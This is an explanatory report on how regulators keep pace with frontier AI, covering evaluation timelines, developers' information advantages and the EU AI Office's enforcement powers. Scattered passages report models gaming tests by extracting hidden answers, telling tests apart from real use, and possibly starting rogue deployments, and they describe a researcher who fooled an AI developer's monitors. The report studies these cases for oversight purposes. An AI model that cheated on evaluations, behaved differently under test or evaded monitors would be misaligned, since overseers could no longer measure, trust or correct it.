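# How AI regulators keep pace with frontier AI development: information, staffing and timelines

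## Why AI development and regulation move at different speeds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the best-known frontier developers in the West; DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among their Chinese rivals. Their models write software, look for security flaws in other people's programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments have begun to regulate these companies but have trouble keeping up. A developer may release a new model every few months, while a public body can take a year to hire people to examine it and longer to write a rule about it.

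The public bodies do different jobs. A rule-maker, usually a legislature or an agency acting under its authority, decides what developers must do. An enforcer checks whether they have complied, and can demand documents or impose fines. A testing institute examines the models and usually cannot give orders. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is mainly an enforcer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are testing institutes. AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, and after two years of that work it released its first public analysis of the trends it had seen, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

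Private evaluators provide some of the expertise that public bodies lack. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It partners with AISI, gives technical assistance to the AI Office, and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Those companies also give METR access to their models, so public bodies that rely on its expertise depend indirectly on the developers' cooperation.

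### What oversight takes

An overseer needs information about a model, staff who can interpret it, infrastructure for testing, and enough time to finish before the results are out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a routine kind of measurement that requires all four. The evaluators first get access to the model and, if it is unreleased, set up access controls. They attach the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and work in steps, and adjust the set-up using a small batch of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all.

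METR's evaluation runs take a day in theory, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and the evaluators start again. Software then flags runs in which the model may have earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task (reward hacking), and several people check each one. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not have the capacity to do this for every notable model, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no figure after its May 2026 update.

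This measurement is the easy case because the method is familiar and the company is willing. An enforcer must also give notice, hear the company's reply and prepare for an appeal. A surplus of one resource also cannot make up for a lack of another. Ten skilled engineers can do little without access to the model, and a complete set of internal documents is of little use to an office where nobody can read them critically.

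Money lets regulators hire staff and buy computing power, but information is harder to get. In most industries, companies know much more about their products than regulators do, a gap called information asymmetry, but frontier AI developers have an unusual head start. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that developers often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them.

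Voluntary access narrows the gap but does not close it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable commercial concern, and METR had secured the right to disclose where redactions affected its findings. Still, an official with only the published version can see where evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning that depends on it.

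### The pacing problem and its relatives

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In February 2026 he called the gap between technological advance and the ability to implement safeguards "a critical challenge", in a statement carried by the news agency AAP in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's experts concede that a yearly publication cannot keep up either.

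The worry that regulation lags behind technology is much older than AI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that any new technology presents society with a dilemma. While the technology is young, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces both problems to adoption. Harmful effects become apparent only as companies build a technology into products, sell it widely and tie other activities to it, and those same steps make it hard to control.

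Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct later, so that a technology stays controllable after it has spread. He did not think better forecasting would solve this dilemma. He listed entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale among the things that make a mature technology rigid.

Frontier AI keeps changing, which complicates the shift from ignorance of a technology's harms to dependence on it. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Evidence about one model's harms may therefore arrive after its users have moved to the next. Each release brings back at least some of the ignorance, while dependence on the companies and their data centres keeps growing.

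This tension forces officials to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for more while harm may occur. The International AI Safety Report calls this choice the "evidence dilemma", and a summary by the law firm Wiggin treats it as one of the fundamental challenges for policymakers. Acting early may burden harmless work or write into law a safeguard that turns out not to help, but a rule that waits for evidence may arrive after the damage. Testing eases the dilemma by producing evidence before harm occurs, but only if the results still describe the models in use when somebody acts on them.

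### How fast the frontier moves

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of pace. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form:

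P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

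The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The frontier stood at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the pace holds, the growth over any delay is:

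growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

One month is 0.28 of a doubling, one year is 3.3 doublings and two years are 6.7. These figures depend on the doubling time, and METR's older estimates of it were longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record since 2019 and about 131 days for the period since 2023.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
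|---|---|---|---|
| One-month review | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| One-year hiring round | 10 times | 7 times | 3.6 times |
| Two-year rule-making | 100 times | 48 times | 13 times |

Regulators fall disproportionately further behind as delays lengthen, because growth in models' time horizons compounds. At tenfold growth a year, horizons grow a hundredfold in two years. A rule drafted for today's models, with their 27-hour horizon, would take effect two years later among models with a horizon of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time human work. Horizons would grow relatively little during a one-month review at any of the three rates. A body that can test and decide within weeks can therefore keep up with new models more closely than one that must legislate first, even if both have the same staff.

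### Why the arithmetic is only an illustration

A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous, and some serious harms don't require long tasks at all. More direct measures of particular dangers change at different rates. In 2025, according to Transformer, the share of real software vulnerabilities for which leading models could write a working exploit in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%. That rise, roughly a tripling in a year, is alarming for people who defend computer networks, but it is slower than the growth in task length.

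The tasks also overstate the models' abilities. They are self-contained, with clear criteria that software can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

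Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this point using data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. Naam extrapolates METR's chart to 1 September 2026 and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. For real internal work, OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller, and Google's is about 9 minutes, which is 177 times smaller. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a different index into METR's units, but the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own warnings about messy work.

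Real-world horizons could be 100 times shorter without changing any figure in the table, provided they doubled at the same rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that holds over a longer period, regulators have more time than the 3.6-month figure implies, at least for ordinary work inside companies.

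It is also unclear how much capability a doubling represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so a claim of "exponential" progress partly reflects the choice of scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the scale on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each multiple of task length. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens comparisons with the early years of the chart more than it weakens the recent trend, because the rise from one hour to 27 hours took place above the 30-minute mark.

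The trend itself seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% error would matter over a two-year delay, putting growth anywhere from about 67 to 170 times. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of METR's tasks were hard enough to test the model properly.

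No one knows how long AI development will continue at its current pace. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Wiggin, describes a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. METR's study at Anthropic suggests, according to Newsroom America's summary, that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. CSET warns that new data may not settle the question, because experts who disagree about how AI research works will interpret the same data differently.

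It seems best to treat "ten times a year" as a measured rate for checkable software work and as a rough estimate for everything else. Even the slowest of the three rates is a problem for regulators, because a two-year rule-making process would end with models whose horizons are 13 times as long as those of the models regulators studied for it.

### Delay by choice

A critic can accept all of METR's numbers and still argue that fast technology makes regulatory delay more harmful but does not cause it. On this view, governments can move quickly when they want to. The UK Parliament, for example, passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week. When governments move slowly on AI, it is often because legislators disagree, ministers want the investment, or the industry has lobbied for time. The AI Act placed duties on model providers from August 2025 but let the Commission fine them only from August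 2026, a delay that the technology did not require. Even shortages of staff and computing power can be political, since a government sets the pay scales and budgets of its own agencies. The term "the pacing problem" then becomes a convenient excuse, because it makes political decisions seem unavoidable.

Some delays in regulating AI are surely due to a lack of political will rather than a lack of technical knowledge, but this is less convincing as a general explanation. A legislature that wants to act still cannot write a sensible rule about a capability it has not heard of, and politicians may hesitate because the evidence is weak. Since political will and technical knowledge affect each other, the cause of each delay has to be judged case by case.

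The most useful evidence is a record of what the agency was doing during the delay. If it was waiting for documents it had requested, or had them but could not interpret them, the technology and the developer's head start explain much of the delay. If it had a complete file and was waiting for a vote, an appointment or a date set by statute, the delay was a choice. An agency's failure to use powers it already had also suggests a choice.

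Regulators in Brussels, London, Washington, Sacramento and Beijing have all had to deal with roughly the same generations of models. Where one acted in weeks and another took years over a similar danger, the speed of the technology cannot explain the difference, though unequal access to the developers might. An incident is close to an experiment, since it can give officials evidence that they lacked the day before. How quickly they then act suggests whether a lack of information had delayed them.

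Staffing shortages are the hardest to classify. A post may be empty because the finance ministry refused to fund it, or because every qualified candidate took a job at a frontier developer for several times the salary. Budget requests, job advertisements and records of where departing staff went can often show which happened.

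## What developers know first, and where they run short themselves

A frontier developer learns about a new model in stages. Engineers watch it improve during training, staff start using it for their own work, testers look for dangerous abilities, and eventually customers get it. Outsiders learn little before that last stage unless the company tells them. How much more the company knows than outsiders varies by stage, and at some stages the company lacks reliable knowledge too.

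### Training, and a lag of nine months

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

During pretraining, engineers watch a figure called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over the whole text:

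loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

Here p1 to pN are the probabilities that the model gave to the N correct tokens. A lower loss is better, and researchers also call it log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

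A developer can read the loss throughout a training run, but outsiders usually can't. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. OpenAI made an exception on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki conceded that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

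Two days later, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the models by release date and fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The change went on for about nine months, from February to 22 November, before outsiders could see it in the data. In nine months at the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. METR's time horizons, at their latest measured rate, grow almost sixfold in nine months.

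OpenAI probably did not recognise a new trend in February either, since one low figure could be a fluke. But pretraining comes before release, so OpenAI had each model's figure before releasing the model and could compare each new figure with the last.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that the jump should have surprised nobody. Around March 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and people in the industry already believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this reading, the steep fall in loss is OpenAI catching up, and AI-driven research isn't needed to explain it. This is a reasonable default explanation. It also suggests that a well-read official could have guessed in the spring that something had changed, but not by how much, which would have given a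 regulator little to act on.

Earlier access to the loss figures would have helped less than the nine months suggest. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so an official who watched only the loss would have thought the company had barely improved its models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two models from those years, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. The loss data may also be unreliable, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

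Developers can see a model's loss fall during training without knowing what the model will be able to do. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers have to find that out by using and testing the model.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. It is probably the largest gap in what regulators can see, because the company is already using the model for real work and holds almost all the evidence about that work.

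When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, it reported that the average researcher's daily use of the model during internal testing, measured in output tokens, was more than twice the highest level for GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). It also reported that the share of research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. OpenAI staff could have followed that growth since about January, while the public read about it in the July product announcement. OpenAI cautioned there that heavier use does not by itself show faster research.

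Anthropic has reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Only the company can judge how much of that code was useful.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best outside look at internal deployment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts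 to stop it.

METR assessed the companies between 16 February and 16 March and published its report on 19 May, about nine weeks later. That is quick for a study of four companies, but METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months. The companies also kept a good deal of control. Any of them could have left without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public. They could redact what they had shared but could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings, partly to protect its working relationships.

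METR concluded from the exercise that periodic reviews of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release (*Progress Report*, 2026). The reasoning seems sound. An agent that could sabotage research or copy itself would have its best opportunity inside the company, perhaps months before release. A test triggered by release would come too late, or never happen if the company didn't release the model.

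### How long the testers get

Outsiders who see a model early most often do so during pre-deployment testing, but the developer's own teams have far more resources. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 GPU hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to run automated attacks against GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do that. OpenAI called this its most extensive evaluation period yet but did not say how many days its staff had, so the public record of testing times mostly covers outside evaluators.

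Those outsiders once had more time. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, down from months. Since then, the testing windows have neither kept shrinking nor recovered. The table draws on miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* up to April 2026, and on METR's own summaries after that. An AI model did much of the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The list leaves out evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so these windows may not be typical.

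| Model | Evaluator | Time | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | Most of the work took a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | The system card and METR differ |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | First access four weeks before release |
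| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Anthropic called it "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Preliminary findings after 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated | First checkpoint 12 days before launch |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | API access, including raw reasoning |
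| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | API access with visible reasoning |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | API access, five tasks |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point during its training. An API lets testers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

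Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Of the testing windows with a stated length, only GPT-5's could have been that long, and only if METR's access lasted until release, which is unclear. Apollo Research, a safety group that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time." Anthropic launched the model without that assessment, which it was free to do.

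### What evaluators can say afterwards

The kind of access matters as much as the number of days. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) and supplemented it with its own tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) looked only at whether the model might greatly speed up AI research. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had kept to its own policy thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims match what its developers intend). A reader who sees "external testing" in a system card could easily assume it covered more.

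Publication can add further delay. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September, but it published them 47 days later, on 9 November (METR, 2026). By then METR had finished its larger study of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that study for its broader understanding.

Developers also have a say over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved them. OpenAI's formal terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, were stricter. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post (METR, 2026). METR had accepted the same arrangement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions on GPT-5.6 after the review and that both sides understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. Still, OpenAI had a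 legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public material, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

These arrangements allow substantive criticism. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, METR received a version that included passages left out of the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) then wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free use of their models. But private evaluators cannot compel companies to take part, so a company that expects a bad review can decline.

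Once a model is released, outsiders can sometimes study it without the developer's help. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without the companies' involvement, since anyone can download and run them. Outsiders can send requests to a closed model after launch, but they still can't see its training record or what it did inside the company.

### Where developers run short

Some of the knowledge regulators lack does not exist anywhere yet, so more access would not provide it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. The model often cheated on METR's software tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.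 METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Tests also become too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests had also stopped distinguishing between models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its earlier research suggests that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated, although well-informed staff can notice things that a benchmark misses.

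Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may notice tests less often, or it may only have stopped writing down that it notices them. Neither OpenAI nor a regulator can find out which by running the same tests for longer.

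Developers can instead monitor models while they work, but the tools for this are also immature. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so monitoring may work well as long as models plan in readable text. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is building tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the company that built a model cannot fully monitor it, a law requiring full monitoring would create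 paperwork but do little to improve safety.

Competition limits how long a company will spend on testing. METR published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its summary of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A 20-business-day test takes four weeks, so at that pace the next model would be out before the testers had finished. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 repeatedly compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, sometimes over a point or two on a benchmark. A company that waited a month by itself would lose ground to rivals that kept releasing models. This constraint is real, but the companies impose it on one another, and a rule that bound all of them would remove much of it.

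Sharing a model carries security risks. For METR's evaluation, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. Evaluators need versions with fewer safeguards to find out what a model can do, but the missing safeguards also make these versions useful to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Access through an API reduces the danger because the model never leaves the company, but every extra organisation with a login gives attackers another way in. Regulators who ask for deeper access will need stronger security, which requires money and specialist staff they may not have.

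Developers must also satisfy several governments at once. In January 2026 METR published a guide for developers' staff to the EU's Code of Practice and to state laws and bills in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses the model under both the company's voluntary safety policy and a separate compliance framework. The burden is probably heaviest for the few specialists who understand both the tests and the legal duties, and regulators are trying to hire the same people. At companies of this size, though, the release schedule seems much more likely than the paperwork to determine how quickly they test.

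### Insiders disagree about the pace

Developers disagree about how fast AI is advancing, so a regulator can't simply ask them. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

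In an interview published on 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This does not strictly contradict the October report. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while other parts of the work get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged, or something may have changed between October and late November. But an official who had read only the interview would have come away with a very different picture from one who had read only the report. The report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it gave figures.

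Views on Anthropic's pace also differ. In the same system card, from September, the company wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Two months earlier, METR's Thomas Kwa had argued from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone probably made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. Both could be right, since research also depends on computing power and waiting for experiments to finish. After examining the company in much more depth in October, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Access to internal data helps people argue about the right evidence, but it does not guarantee an answer.

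Anthropic polled its staff and US adults in August and found that they largely agreed on what AI could already do but differed more about its future (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* described a similar split between most people, who were debating whether AI had plateaued, and Silicon Valley, which was debating whether progress was exponential or even faster.

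The staff may expect more because they have seen unreleased models and internal trends, or because they chose to work at an AI company and have a financial stake in its success. The survey can't separate these explanations. Insiders' forecasts are therefore less useful to a regulator than the records behind them, such as loss curves, logs of internal use and incident files. A regulator could use these records to check whether the staff's confidence is justified, but outsiders currently see them only when a company chooses to share them.

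## The EU AI Office and its first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand records that developers had previously shared only voluntarily. The Office is the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, more than five years after the European Commission proposed the law. The unit responsible for the most capable models then had about 40 people.

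### More than five years from proposal to powers

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | – |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 8 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply | 6 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 6 |
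| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties | 12 |
| December 2027 | Postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply | 16 |

The 2021 proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and negotiators then added such rules to the draft. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the Act, presents the agreement of December 2023 as a swift reaction to a disruptive technology. The political deal came about a year after ChatGPT, which is fast for EU law-making, but nobody could enforce it for another 32 months.

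For the last 12 of those months, companies had duties that the Office could not yet enforce. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the month the duties began and GPT-5.6 less than four weeks before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, so the Office could not compel anything about either model, or any released between them, at launch. The interval was of some use to companies that needed to prepare. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach during that period as very cooperative.

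The rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, were also due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the AI omnibus, that would delay them because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

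Parliament and the member states agreed on the omnibus on 7 May 2026, less than six months after the proposal. The speed suggests that EU legislators can act within months when a deadline is close, although an amendment is much easier to negotiate than a new law. The postponement did not affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### What the Office can do

The Act gives the Office a series of increasingly intrusive powers over model providers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains them in the order in which the Office would normally use them.

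Under Article 91, the Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data, reports on the model and other evidence of compliance. If a company does not answer a request for information, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

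Under Article 92, the Office can test a model if the provider's documents are insufficient or if the Office's scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or ask for the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Unlike a private evaluator, the Office does not have to accept a refusal, because the Commission can fine the provider.

Under Article 93, the Office can tell a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. Before taking any of these measures, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action, as it often does in competition cases. A recall would work well for a model that runs on the provider's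 own computers, but would do little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed 9 billion euros for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, applies the same maximum to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for those failures. The Act's highest fines, 7% of turnover, are for prohibited practices (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

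A developer does not need the Office's permission to release a model. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and its recitals largely exclude those used purely for internal processes. The Office is therefore in a strong position to ask about a model that Europeans can already use, but probably in a much weaker one while a developer is using a model only internally.

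### The Code of Practice and the Scientific Panel

The Act states providers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it, and about 1,000 participants could comment. The drafters missed their deadline of 2 May 2025. An official said the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). The Code came out that July, about three weeks before the duties began.

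By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta was the most prominent provider that had not. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance some other way. According to the Commission's guidelines, they can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Code also helps a small office, because officials can compare companies' reports more easily when they follow the same format.

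The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to outside expertise. Its 60 independent members advise the Office and, on request, national authorities, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). They can carry out evaluations for the Office. They can also issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which allows the Office to begin an evaluation even if its own staff have not noticed a problem.

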